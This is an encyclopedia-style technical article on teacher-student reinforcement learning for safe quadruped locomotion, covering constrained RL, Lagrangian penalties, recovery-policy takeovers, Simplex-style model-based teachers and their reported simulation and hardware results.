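# Teacher-student reinforcement learning for safe robot locomotion

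## Safety teachers, performance students and the ways one can shape the other

Teacher-student reinforcement learning for safe robot locomotion is a family of methods for training walking robots while keeping them from falling, breaking parts or hitting things. The student is a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the robot senses to what it does, and it is trained for speed, efficiency or accuracy. The teacher is a controller or policy that is responsible for safety, either by acting in the student's place or by influencing what the student learns. Some teachers are derived from equations of the robot's mechanics, while others are trained. Other names for the teacher include recovery policy, guardian, HA-Teacher and PHY-Teacher.

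The division exists because reinforcement learning improves behaviour by trial and error, and a legged robot's errors can damage the machine. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that no motor acts directly on the trunk of a legged robot, which leaves it vulnerable to falls, and that engineers lack a reliable way to return it to a starting pose before the next attempt. Most researchers therefore train the policy in a physics simulator, where a fall damages nothing, and then transfer it to the robot. This is still risky because simulators only approximate motors, communication delays and the contact between foot and ground.

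### Learning to walk by trial and error

A quadruped robot with twelve motorised joints might be commanded to walk forward at half a metre per second. Fifty times a second, its computer reads the joint angles, the joint speeds and the tilt and turning rate of the trunk, and sends each joint a target angle. A simple control law then pulls the joint towards its target, much as a damped spring would. The state is the complete condition of the robot and its surroundings. The sensor readings are an observation, which covers only part of the state. For example, no sensor on the robot directly measures how slippery the ground is. The action is the set of twelve target angles, and the policy, written π, selects it. Many policies add randomness to the action so that the robot tries movements it would otherwise never make.

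After each step the learning algorithm receives a reward, a single number that rates what just happened. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, use three reward terms for their walking robots: a penalty for departing from the commanded velocity, a penalty on squared joint torque (the turning force at a joint) and a penalty for abrupt changes in the joint targets. The algorithm does not maximise any one reward, however. It maximises the return, the sum of rewards over time, and usually a discounted version:

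return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and fifty decisions a second, a reward two seconds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. A lunge may bring the quadruped up to speed at once but topple it a second later, and γ determines how much the fall counts against the early gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize a policy's expected return, J(π), which is averaged over chance events.

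A value function estimates the return a robot can expect from its current state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the value of a state as the expected return from starting there and following a particular policy from then on. A stumbling quadruped may earn a high reward because it is moving at exactly the commanded speed, yet the value of its state is low. A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Both obey a consistency rule called the Bellman equation: the value of the present situation equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next one. An algorithm can therefore improve its estimates from single steps, without waiting for the walk to end.

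Many algorithms train two neural networks together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates a value function. The algorithm uses the critic's output to estimate whether an action led to a better or worse result than the policy usually achieves from that state. If the quadruped shifts its weight before lifting a foot and reaches a state with a high estimated value, the update makes that shift more likely.

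Algorithms differ in whose experience they can learn from, which matters for teacher-student schemes. On-policy algorithms learn only from data collected by the current policy and discard it after each update. OpenAI describes this as trading sample efficiency for stability. Off-policy algorithms draw training batches from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions. Each transition records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Off-policy algorithms can reuse this data because the Bellman equation holds for a transition regardless of which policy selected the action. The size of the buffer needs tuning because, according to OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a learner that uses only its latest data will overfit to it, and one that uses too much data may learn slowly.

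Ha and colleagues report that on-policy algorithms, above all proximal policy optimisation (PPO), are the usual choice for legged robots because simulators supply data easily. Researchers turn to off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) when data are scarce. A teacher also affects the choice, because the behaviour policy, which selects the actions that reach the motors, becomes a mixture of teacher and student. On-policy methods assume that the behaviour policy is the same as the policy being trained, as *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) notes, whereas off-policy methods allow the two to differ. An off-policy student can therefore learn from steps its teacher took, while an on-policy student must either correct for the difference mathematically or leave those steps out.

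### Limits alongside rewards

One way to make a robot careful is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it does something dangerous, but the right size for the penalty is hard to choose. A fast gait that sometimes falls will outscore a slower one that stays upright if the penalty is too small, and the robot may learn to stand still if it is too large. Kim and colleagues observe that locomotion researchers often balance more than ten such terms, and that the right weights depend on the robot.

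A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) separates what the robot should achieve from what it must avoid. Alongside the reward it defines one or more costs, each with a limit d, and poses the problem as:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_c(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs, calculated like the return. Suppose the quadruped incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which its trunk is too low, and its engineer will tolerate this in one step out of a hundred. With γ = 0.99, the discounted weights add up to 100, so the limit is d = 0.01 × 100 = 1. The engineer chooses how often the trunk may be too low, and the algorithm has to find the penalty that enforces this limit.

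A common method for finding that penalty uses a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which acts as an adjustable price on cost. The policy trains to maximise J(π) − λJ_c(π), and after each round the algorithm revises the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_c(π) − d))

K is a small step size. Continuing the example, suppose K = 0.1 and the early policy, which sags badly, has a cost of 3 against its limit of 1. Each update then raises λ by 0.2. If the cost has not changed after five updates, λ has risen from 0 to 1, and a unit of cost now counts as much as a unit of reward. As λ rises, postures that keep the trunk up score relatively better, and the cost begins to drop. The multiplier stops rising once the cost reaches 1, and falls by 0.05 per update if the cost drops to 0.5.

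The weakness of the method is that the multiplier reacts late. Because it accumulates past violations, it peaks just as the cost returns to its limit, and it keeps pushing the cost down. The robot becomes more cautious than it needs to be, the multiplier decays, and the cost climbs back over the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify these swings as typical of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error. They add one term that responds to the present violation and another that responds when the cost is rising, so that the multiplier can change before the limit is breached. The multiplier can also grow so large that it destabilises learning when a robot takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*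 (2021) addresses this by normalising the multipliers so that their combined weight stays bounded.

Even a well-tuned multiplier adjusts the penalty only after violations occur. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs of convergence rely on changing λ more slowly than the policy, which implies that training may produce many rule-breaking policies before the penalty takes full effect. Running those policies in a simulator uses computing time, but on a physical quadruped each of them moves real legs.

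### What a constraint can promise

Kim and colleagues give their robots a long list of costs, and four of them illustrate the range.

| Quantity | Cost at each step | Form of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 1/12 for each of twelve joints outside its motor's specification | Small probability |
| Body height and tilt | 1 if the centre of mass is too low or too high, or the trunk too tilted | Small probability |
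| Body contact | 1 if any part other than a foot touches the ground, or the robot strikes itself | Small probability |
| Foot contact speed | Average speed at which the contact points slide | Average, in metres per second |

The limit on sliding speed is deliberately an average, because a foot may slip a little on wet ground and the engineer wants the typical slip to be small. Body height needs a stricter limit, because a robot passing under a low beam has to stay below it at every step. Kim and colleagues could in principle set the permitted probability of a violation to zero, but they find this hard to satisfy when both the policy and the terrain involve chance, so they use a small positive value.

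Discounting aside, a CMDP with a one per cent allowance for violations does not distinguish harmless violations from dangerous ones. A quadruped that makes fifty decisions a second for 100 seconds makes 5,000 in total, so the allowance covers fifty of them. Fifty isolated, harmless dips of the trunk would use it up, and so would one full second on the ground. A state-wise constraint instead requires the robot to stay within a safety set, such as a range of body heights and speeds, at every step. Some researchers try to bring the multiplier closer to this standard. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a separate multiplier to each state, so that a dangerous posture incurs a large penalty even if the average is good. However, these penalties must still be learned during training, and they do not protect the robot until then.

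Constraints can also differ in how severely training responds to a breach. *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion* (Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis, 2020) sorts constraints for ANYmal, a 33 kg quadruped, into three grades. Soft constraints enter the reward as penalties. Hard constraints enter the policy update as costs, and one of them requires that when only two feet are on the ground, they are not on the same side. No-go constraints end the training episode when breached, for example when fewer than two feet touch the ground. The same quantity can appear in several grades, and joint speed has a separate threshold in each. "Hard" describes how the algorithm handles a constraint during optimisation and does not guarantee that the robot will never break it.

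When a safety limit applies during training matters as much as how strict it is. Stooke and colleagues describe the more demanding goal, which requires every policy in the training sequence to respect the limit, not just the last one. Kim and colleagues set this goal aside because they train in simulation, where safe exploration is unimportant. It may be the most important goal for a robot that learns on its own hardware.

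Safety during training does not guarantee safety after deployment, or the reverse. A policy that stayed within its limits in simulation may exceed them on real ground. A student may also finish training without falling because a teacher intervened whenever it stumbled, then fall as soon as the teacher is removed. A count of falls is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the teacher was still active.

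### Two meanings of "teacher"

In research on legged robots, "teacher-student" most often refers to a difference in knowledge. Ha and colleagues trace the approach to "learning by cheating", a method from Chen and colleagues that Lee and colleagues applied to quadrupeds in 2020. The teacher trains in simulation with privileged information, which the simulator can supply but the deployed robot cannot sense directly, such as ground friction or the exact shape of the terrain under each foot. The student then learns through distillation to reproduce the teacher's actions, or some of its internal features, from a history of ordinary sensor readings. This history can replace the missing information because events such as a foot slipping affect the joint measurements.

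A safety teacher is useful because it keeps the robot within safe states, sometimes with a mathematical proof that it will do so under stated assumptions. Unlike a privileged teacher, it may sense no more than its student does, and it may walk more slowly or less gracefully. A privileged teacher's student does well if it comes close to matching its teacher, whereas a performance student should end up better at the task than its safety teacher, so copying the teacher is not enough.

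Some systems combine the two. Kim and colleagues train a teacher that has privileged information and must satisfy the constraints in the table, then train a student with ordinary sensors to imitate it. The constraints apply only during the teacher's training. They affect the student only through the actions it copies, so experiments are needed to check whether the student also satisfies them.

### Channels from teacher to student

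A teacher can act on a student in at least seven ways, and many schemes use several at once.

- In a takeover, the teacher's action replaces the student's on the robot for one or more steps, as in the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, trusted one.
- Through stored experience, transitions that the teacher produced enter the replay buffer and the student trains on them.
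- With corrected actions, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in a state the student reached, and that action becomes a training label, as in the imitation method DAgger.
- An imitation loss penalises the distance between the student's action and the teacher's; Gangapurwala and colleagues use one to copy a model-based trotting controller between rounds of reinforcement learning.
- A reward term lowers the student's reward when it needs the teacher's help or strays from what the teacher would permit.
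- With a filtered action, a safety filter changes the student's proposal as little as possible to meet a safety condition, often a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of its safety set.
- Through shared observations or features, the student receives or learns to reproduce information that the teacher uses, such as a compressed description of the terrain.

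Takeover and filtering change the robot's movement immediately, so they can protect it even when the student has learned nothing. On their own, however, they do not change the student's network. The other channels change what the student learns, but offer little protection until the student has learned from them. This is a strong reason to combine the two kinds, particularly when training on hardware.

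Combining a safety teacher with a performance student raises the question of which action to record for training. Suppose the student proposes a lunge, a filter shortens it to an ordinary step, and the quadruped lands safely. If the replay buffer pairs the lunge with the safe landing, the critic will learn to rate lunges as harmless. If the buffer records the shortened step instead, the data are accurate but don't show that the proposed lunge was dangerous. A reward penalty for each correction can supply that information, but it may also drive the student away from the edge of the safety set, where the fastest gaits may lie.

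## A recovery policy that takes over while a quadruped learns

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, used takeover to let a physical quadruped learn new gaits. The teacher, which they call the safe recovery policy, steadies the robot whenever it comes close to falling. The student, which they call the learner policy, controls the robot the rest of the time, and only the student keeps learning. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, compares the teacher to training wheels on a bicycle.

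### Taking over and handing back

Yang and colleagues count a fall when the trunk drops to less than 0.1 m above the ground. Well before that point the robot enters the safety trigger set, which contains the states in which it is close to falling but the teacher can still save it. For the Laikago, a 24 kg quadruped, the teacher takes over if any of these conditions holds:

- the trunk is lower than 0.40 m or higher than 0.55 m
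- it tilts by more than 0.26 radians (about 15 degrees) to the side, forwards or backwards
- it moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s
- it rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second.

The speed limits are needed because a robot can be level and at the right height while already drifting into a fall. Yang and colleagues based the limits on the capture point, which is where a robot would have to step to come to a stop. They started with limits that kept this point within 0.15 m for the Laikago and 0.1 m for the smaller Unitree A1. They then ran a random policy on a real A1 and adjusted the limits until the teacher could prevent falls.

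The teacher and student share a two-level design. A neural network sets the stepping frequency, the timing of the legs and, in some tasks, how far apart to place the feet. A model predictive controller (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the robot, turns those settings into motor torques. Even an untrained student therefore moves the legs through a working controller, so its early mistakes are less violent than random joint commands would be.

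For the simulated experiments, Yang and colleagues first trained the teacher's network by disturbing the robot at random and rewarding it for standing still at the right height, then froze the network. On the real robot, an MPC controller tuned in simulation worked better, so they used that instead. They suggest that the controller transferred more easily because it had fewer parameters to tune.

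During a takeover, Yang and colleagues use a simplified model of how the trunk moves to predict what would happen if the student acted for the next w steps. If none of the predicted states lies in the trigger set, the student resumes control. Otherwise the teacher continues. The default in simulation is ten steps of 0.016 seconds, so the prediction covers 0.16 seconds. This test is meant to stop control from passing back and forth, which could happen if the student regained control as soon as the robot left the trigger set and then repeated the movement that caused the trouble. The test applies only during a takeover, so the student is free to explore right up to the edge of the trigger set.

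### What the student learns from a takeover

When the teacher acts, the training data still record the action the student proposed, paired with the reward the robot received minus a penalty of 1 for every step under the teacher. In the earlier example, where a safety mechanism turns a lunge into an ordinary step, the data would show a lunge followed by a safe landing and a penalty. Yang and colleagues justify this by treating the teacher as part of the environment, so the student has to learn that the teacher steps in when it proposes a lunge.

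The student can learn from this data which situations lead to a takeover, but not how to get out of them, because the data does not include the teacher's corrective actions as examples to copy.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) also object in *SafeExplorer* that treating takeover steps as the student's own steps biases every update of an on-policy algorithm. The bias may be smaller than this suggests when the data record the actions the student proposed. A proposed action that the teacher overrides does not affect what happens next, so its contribution should average out over many samples and leave only noise.

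Daneshmand and colleagues' method leaves takeover steps out of the policy update, but still counts what happened during them when it evaluates the student's earlier actions. It also trains the student to imitate the teacher, using only takeovers that returned the robot to its safe region. They tested the method in simulation, with ten training runs for each robot. On Ant, a four-legged test model, 8.7% of takeovers ended in a fall, yet every run reached the target reward of 2,250. None of the five comparison methods, including one that handled takeover data as Yang and colleagues do, reached it in any run.

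Imitation contributed much of that gain. It raised the final reward by 2,524 points on Ant and by 1,036 on a simulated Unitree Go1, but slightly lowered it on HalfCheetah, a two-legged model on which the teacher rarely failed. Copying the teacher's recoveries seems to help most when the teacher cannot reliably rescue the student.

### What the performance bound covers

The hand-back test relies on an approximate model of the robot, so Yang and colleagues analyse how much a wrong model could cost. They simplify the problem to following a known safe trajectory for W steps, where the cost is the total distance from that trajectory. They then compare a controller that plans as it goes with an approximate model, T̂, against one that plans in advance with the true model, T. Both models are linear. In the true model the next state is As + Ba, where s is the state and a the action, and the approximate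 model uses the matrices Â and B̂ instead. The result is:

E[cost(T̂)] ≤ E[cost(T)] + 2^(α/2 + 1) · G · W · |σ₁(A − Â)|^α · ( |σ₁(B − B̂)|^α · a_max^α · 2/(α + 2) + ‖s₁‖^α )

Here σ₁ measures the size of a matrix error, a_max is the size of the largest action, s₁ is the starting state, and G and α describe how sharply the robot's motion can respond to a change in its input. The added term grows in proportion to the number of steps and is zero when the model is exact. The error in A multiplies the whole term, so an error in B alone adds nothing, which is hard to reconcile with a real robot because B describes what the robot's actions do.

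Yang and colleagues call this an upper bound on task performance in their abstract, but it limits a cost, so it restricts how much worse the robot can do. It does not limit the number of falls. The bound also assumes that actions are bounded and that the same linear equations hold throughout, whereas the forces on a legged robot change abruptly each time a foot lands. Yang and colleagues argue that the motion is roughly linear over a short enough time step, and they leave the non-linear case to future work. Evidence that the teacher keeps the robot upright therefore has to come from experiments.

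### Four tasks in simulation, three on hardware

Yang and colleagues set four tasks. In efficient gait, the robot earns more reward for using less energy. In catwalk, it has to walk with its left and right feet close together, which makes it less stable. In two-leg balance, it stands on one front foot and the diagonally opposite rear foot. In pacing, the legs on each side move together and the robot has to match a target speed.

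They ran all four tasks on a simulated Laikago, with five training runs for each method, and compared their scheme with four others:

- TRPO, an on-policy algorithm that ignores safety
- TRPO with a penalty for falling
- PCPO, which corrects each policy update to satisfy a cost limit
- Recovery RL, which also has a recovery policy but uses a neural network to decide when it should act.

On average, the new scheme had 48.6% fewer falls than these baselines, with similar or better rewards. This figure comes entirely from simulation, and the robot still fell in 2.46% of training attempts in catwalk, 7.19% in two-leg balance and 9.50% in pacing. Yang and colleagues attribute many of the pacing falls to the takeover itself. The teacher uses a different gait, and the sudden switch makes the robot wobble.

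The simulated catwalk task also shows how much the hand-back test contributes.

| Method | Falls | Uses of the teacher | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 10 steps ahead | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 20 steps ahead | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking 20 steps ahead cut falls by 63% compared with no look-ahead. The rewards varied so much between runs that the small differences among the first three rows mean little. Tightening the trigger set was a worse trade-off. When Yang and colleagues halved the limits on sideways and rolling speed, uses of the teacher more than doubled and the reward fell from 1,575 to 677. Falls dropped only from 335 to 275, which is less than the variation between runs.

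The real-robot experiments used an A1 weighing 12.7 kg and covered three of the tasks. The table lists data-collection time separately from total hardware time, which includes walking back to the starting position. The total hardware time comes from Yang and colleagues' project page.

| Task | Starting policy | Data collection / total time | Falls | Share of steps under the teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
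| Efficient gait | Untrained | 45 / 94 min | 0 | 20% at first, almost 0% later | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | Untrained | 29 / 87 min | 0 | 6.8% in the first round | Feet 40.9% closer together than normal |
| Two-leg balance | Pre-trained in simulation | 28 / 115 min | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% later | Up to four jumps in a row |

The abstract's claim of fewer than five falls in 115 minutes refers only to two-leg balance. Yang reports exactly four falls, or one for every seven minutes of data. The team's accounts differ on whether the pre-trained policy had completed one jump or two.

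These results are impressive for a robot learning on real hardware, but they come from a simplified version of the method. The hand-back test took too much computing time for the real robot, so Yang and colleagues switched off the look-ahead and made each takeover last one second. In simulation, the version without look-ahead fell 551 times, only about 9% less often than Recovery RL.

The hardware comparison is limited too. Yang and colleagues left out most baselines because the robot could not complete the ten attempts needed for a single policy update without falling. They did test Recovery RL on the catwalk task, where the robot did not fall in the first round with either method. However, the teacher controlled 75.6% of the steps with Recovery RL and 6.8% with their method. On this evidence, their method's advantage on hardware was that the student got far more practice.

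### Reliance on rescue

A student that never pays for its mistakes can learn to depend on its teacher. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that pays 5 with probability 0.7 and ends in a fall costing 20 with probability 0.3. A safe route always pays 2. Without a teacher, the shortcut has an expected value of:

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5

The robot should take the safe route. But if a teacher prevents every fall without penalizing the student, the shortcut is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and training will favour it. If the student receives a penalty c for each takeover, the shortcut is worth 3.5 − 0.3c, which is below 2 only when c is more than 5. With any smaller penalty, the student will learn to take a route that is disastrous without the teacher.

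The penalty of 1 per step in Yang and colleagues' system discourages this but does not rule it out. The total penalty grows with the length of the takeover. In the example's units, and ignoring discounting, a takeover would have to last more than five steps to make the safe route better. The one-second takeovers on the real robot would far exceed that, since they last about sixty steps at 0.016 seconds each. However, the real tasks have their own reward scales, and the penalty is not tied to the damage that a fall would cause. Yang and colleagues say that the choice of penalty can affect learning and that they plan to study it further.

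In efficient gait, the teacher's share of control dropped almost to zero, which is consistent with the student having learned to stay safe. In two-leg balance, however, the teacher still controlled the robot for two-thirds of the steps at the end of training. Yang and colleagues don't report how often a trained student falls with the teacher switched off, so even the efficient-gait result doesn't show how the student would handle the rare stumbles that the teacher used to correct.

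Research on shields, which block unsafe actions before an agent can take them, suggests that a penalty may not be enough to teach an agent to act safely on its own. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents trained to play a two-player version of the game Snake. Some trained with a shield and lost 100 points for every blocked action. Without the shield, they then broke the safety rules more often than agents that had never trained with one. This may be because the shield also blocked actions that only risked a collision, so the agents never learned which ones would cause one. A student whose teacher intervenes early could have the same problem.

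*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes phasing out the shield by applying it with a probability that shrinks over time, so that the agent begins to experience the consequences of its unsafe actions. This is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot would suffer some of the falls that the teacher was there to prevent.

### Keeping the recovery policy after training

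Another way to deal with reliance is to keep the recovery policy on the robot permanently. Two later systems do this, and both use a learned safety critic, a neural network that predicts failure, to decide when to switch policies. The critic's predictions depend on which policy's failures it learned from. Yang and colleagues argue that takeovers were frequent in Recovery RL because its critic had learned from a policy designed to cause as many violations as possible and therefore treated ordinary movements as dangerous.

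He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, trained their critic on the policy that it would supervise. They first taught a simulated Unitree Go1 to run to a goal among obstacles, with a large penalty for collisions. They then froze this agile policy, recorded 200,000 runs and trained a critic to predict whether it would reach the goal without a collision. The critic learns a reach-avoid value, V, which follows this rule (in training they use a slightly discounted version):

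V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } }

Here s′ is the next state, ζ is positive when the robot collides, and l is zero or negative once the robot has reached its goal. A negative V means the agile policy should arrive safely, while a positive V means it will collide or fail to arrive. The recovery policy takes over when V rises to −0.05, which leaves a small margin for error.

The critic also guides the recovery by evaluating possible forward, sideways and turning speeds. The computer picks the combination that brings the robot closest to its goal while keeping V below the threshold. The recovery policy, which He and colleagues trained separately to change speed quickly, then carries out that command. This lets the robot steer around an obstacle when braking alone would leave it stuck.

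He and colleagues compared the full system in simulation with the agile policy alone and with a single policy trained using a Lagrange multiplier.

| Controller | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Lagrange multiplier | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

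The recovery policy prevented about three-quarters of the collisions, but the robot reached its goal barely more often, because most of the runs that would have ended in a collision ran out of time instead. Timing out is still better than colliding for a robot moving at 2 m/s near people. On a real Go1, the full system succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three test sites, and the robot reached a peak speed of 3.1 m/s.

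The critic protects the robot only from hazards that it has learned about and that the robot can detect. It was trained on stationary obstacles, so He and colleagues warn that the robot may still hit something that moves faster than the recovery policy can move the robot. In a dim corridor, the robot's one collision was with an object that its vision system had missed.

*SAC-Loco* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) addresses pushes and pulls instead of obstacles. Its main policy yields to an outside force by an adjustable amount. Its recovery policy moves the feet towards a capture point corrected for that force, and turns the body so that the force acts along its length, the direction in which a quadruped is more stable. Each policy is also a student that learned from a privileged teacher that could measure the force directly.

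To train the critic, Zhang and colleagues pushed the simulated robot until the main policy failed, and stored the states from the 150 time steps before each failure. They restarted the simulator from those states with the recovery policy in control, recorded whether it saved the robot, and trained the critic to predict the outcome. In their experiments, the recovery policy took over when its predicted chance of success dropped below 0.9, while it was still likely to work.

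In simulation, the robot withstood 99.3% of pushes between 200 and 300 newtons, compared with 67.3% and 80.8% under the two competing controllers. Between 500 and 600 newtons, it withstood 84.1%, compared with 18.2% and 35.9%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the critic with a simple limit on how fast the trunk could tip, the success rate dropped from 90.8% to 68.4% for pushes between 300 and 600 newtons but barely changed below 300 newtons.

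The hardware test is less informative. A person tried to make a Unitree Go2 fall by pulling it with a rope. Zhang and colleagues collected five failures for each competing controller, at average peak forces of 120 and 194 newtons, and saw none with their own. They do not say how many pulls their controller withstood or how strong those pulls were.

The fast policy does not learn from the recovery policy in either system. Instead, the fast policy's runs and failures provide training data for the critic, and in SAC-Loco they also provide starting states for training the recovery policy. This separation avoids the problem in the shortcut example. Both fast policies trained in a simulator without rescue, so training exposed them to the full consequences of their failures. The drawback is that the fast policy never improves from being rescued, so a robot can keep repeating a mistake and needing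 rescue from it.

A safety critic can also influence a policy without ever taking control. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) use one to choose what a simulated robot practises. The critic predicts future safety costs from tilting, legs folding too close to the body and contact with the thighs or shanks (lower legs). Training returns more often to the terrains, commands and random disturbances with the worst predictions, while the reward and the learning algorithm's objective stay the same. Only the finished policy goes onto the robot. In 300 crossings of a raised step, a real ANYmal struck its shanks in 10.7% of attempts, compared with 29.0% after training that favoured conditions in which the robot was improving fastest. But foot scuffs, which the safety cost did not include, rose from 14.3 to 29.0 per hundred crossings.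 Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that the policy had shifted contact from the shanks to the feet.

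## A model-based controller that takes over and supplies training data

The recovery policies described so far were either trained networks or controllers tuned by experiment, so only tests could show how reliable they were. Another group of researchers computes the teacher from the robot's equations of motion and proves, under stated assumptions, that it will bring the robot back to safety. Their systems store the teacher's action during a takeover, whereas Yang and colleagues store the action the student proposed.

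### A simple controller behind a complex one

These systems build on the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha summed up in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. Simplex pairs a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a slower or clumsier one that is simple enough that engineers can prove it keeps the machine within its limits. The complex controller normally drives the machine, while a small monitoring program checks the machine's state against a boundary. If the state crosses the boundary, the simple controller takes over.

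The safety argument depends only on the monitor and the simple controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the complex controller without repeating the proof. However, the boundary has to lie well inside the machine's true limits because the simple controller needs time to act.

Neural Simplex uses a neural network as the complex controller. In *Runtime Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2025) object to two features of this and similar designs. First, the network cannot learn from the backup controller, so it may keep making the mistake that caused the takeover. Second, the backup relies on a fixed model of the machine, which may be badly wrong on unfamiliar ground. Their system adds the backup's actions to the student's training data and recomputes the backup controller for each takeover.

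### Storing the teacher's action instead of the student's

The student in this system uses Phy-DRL, short for physics-regulated deep reinforcement learning. Its action has two parts:

a_student = a_network + F·s

Here, s is the difference between the robot's state and the desired state, and F is a fixed matrix that engineers calculate from a simplified linear model of the robot. If the robot is walking too slowly, the term F·s commands an acceleration proportional to the shortfall. The network learns what to add to that command. An untrained student therefore starts with a rough controller that already works, much as Yang and colleagues' student does.

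Phy-DRL also uses physics in its reward. It defines a safety envelope, an ellipsoid of states inside the safety set, by the condition sᵀPs ≤ 1. The matrix P sets the weight of each error, so sᵀPs works like a squared distance from the desired state. The main part of the reward is how much this squared distance falls in one step, so a robot that drifts towards the edge of the envelope loses reward before it breaks any limit. A second part covers goals such as saving energy. Phy-DRL has its own safety proof, but Cao and colleagues point out that the proof holds only if the real robot does not differ too much from the model.

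The teacher takes over when sᵀPs rises above 1. For each step of the takeover, the system replaces the network's action in the replay buffer:

a_network ← a_teacher − F·s

If the fixed term commands a forward acceleration of 1 m/s² while the teacher brakes at 2 m/s², the buffer records −3 m/s² as the network's action, because the network would have had to output that value to match the teacher. The system also recalculates the reward for the corrected action.

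As in the earlier lunge example, these data are accurate but omit the action the student proposed. The student can still learn something from the step before the takeover, because it chose that action itself and the buffer stores the action with the lower reward for moving away from the desired state.

Cao and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained students with and without it, using ten random seeds from each of two starting positions. The corrected students learned faster and more steadily, and earned higher rewards. This is good evidence that the teacher's data help the student, beyond the benefit of the takeovers.

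They also switched the teacher off to see what the student had learned. After five episodes of training, the student kept the cart and pole within the safety set from ten random starting positions. After twenty episodes, it kept them within the smaller safety envelope and brought them closer to the target. By then the teacher rarely needed to act.

The hardware test used a Unitree A1 quadruped. The student had trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, and on the real robot it had to walk at 0.35 m/s. Cao and colleagues compared the full system, including the teacher, with a Phy-DRL policy that had trained with random delays and friction to prepare it for real conditions. In the first 15-second episode, the full system kept the robot within its limits, but the Phy-DRL policy did not. The full system also kept the robot within its limits when a person kicked it, pushed it sideways or dropped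 a payload of about 1.8 kg on its back.

The most useful part of the hardware test is a comparison with the teacher switched off. Yang and colleagues do not report one for their system. After 20 episodes, or 300 seconds of walking, the student could stay safe without the teacher. But the evidence is videos and plots of individual runs, without counts of falls or repeated trials, so it does not show how often the student would fail.

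The safety limits were also loose. They allowed the height of the robot's centre of mass to vary by 0.15 m from its target, which was 0.24 m in simulation. If the target was the same on the real robot, the body could sink to 0.09 m and still be within the safety set, although Yang and colleagues count anything below 0.1 m as a fall.

### The region where the student acts alone

*Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar design to a simulated Unitree Go2 that has to cross rough ground. The teacher is called HA-Teacher, for "high-assurance", and the student HP-Student, for "high-performance". A planner maps the ground from depth-camera images, treats anything taller than the robot's body as an obstacle and sends the robot a desired motion. The robot follows a series of waypoints to its destination.

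Teacher and student both receive the tracking error, e, which is the difference between the robot's actual and desired state. It has ten components: body height, three angles of orientation, three velocities and three turning rates. The safety set limits some of them:

S = { e : −c ≤ C·e ≤ c }

The matrix C selects the errors that have limits, and c contains the limits. The self-learning region, L, has the same form but multiplies every limit by a factor η between 0 and 1:

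L = { e : −ηc ≤ C·e ≤ ηc }

In the experiments, the robot has a target speed of 0.4 m/s with a tolerance of 0.4 m/s, and a target height of 0.3 m with a tolerance of 0.15 m. The factor η is 0.7.

| Quantity | Target | Safety set | Student acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.4 m/s | 0 to 0.8 m/s | 0.12 to 0.68 m/s |
| Body height | 0.3 m | 0.15 to 0.45 m | 0.195 to 0.405 m |

The gap between the two regions gives the teacher time to respond. Sensors, computers and motors introduce delays, so a teacher that took over only when the robot reached the edge of the safety set would act too late.

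The teacher takes over when the robot moves from the self-learning region into the gap. For example, if the robot speeds up from 0.67 to 0.70 m/s, the teacher takes over even though the robot is still 0.1 m/s below the safety limit. The teacher then keeps control for a fixed number of steps, τ, which Cai and colleagues call the teaching horizon.

This rule has two weaknesses. First, it responds only when the robot crosses a boundary, so if a takeover ended with the robot still in the gap, the student would regain control and the teacher could not return until the robot had re-entered the self-learning region and left it again. Second, a fast change in speed could carry the robot across the whole gap in one step. Cai and colleagues allow accelerations of up to 10 m/s². If the robot made fifty decisions a second, its speed could change by 0.2 m/s per step, which is more than the gap's width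 of 0.12 m/s.

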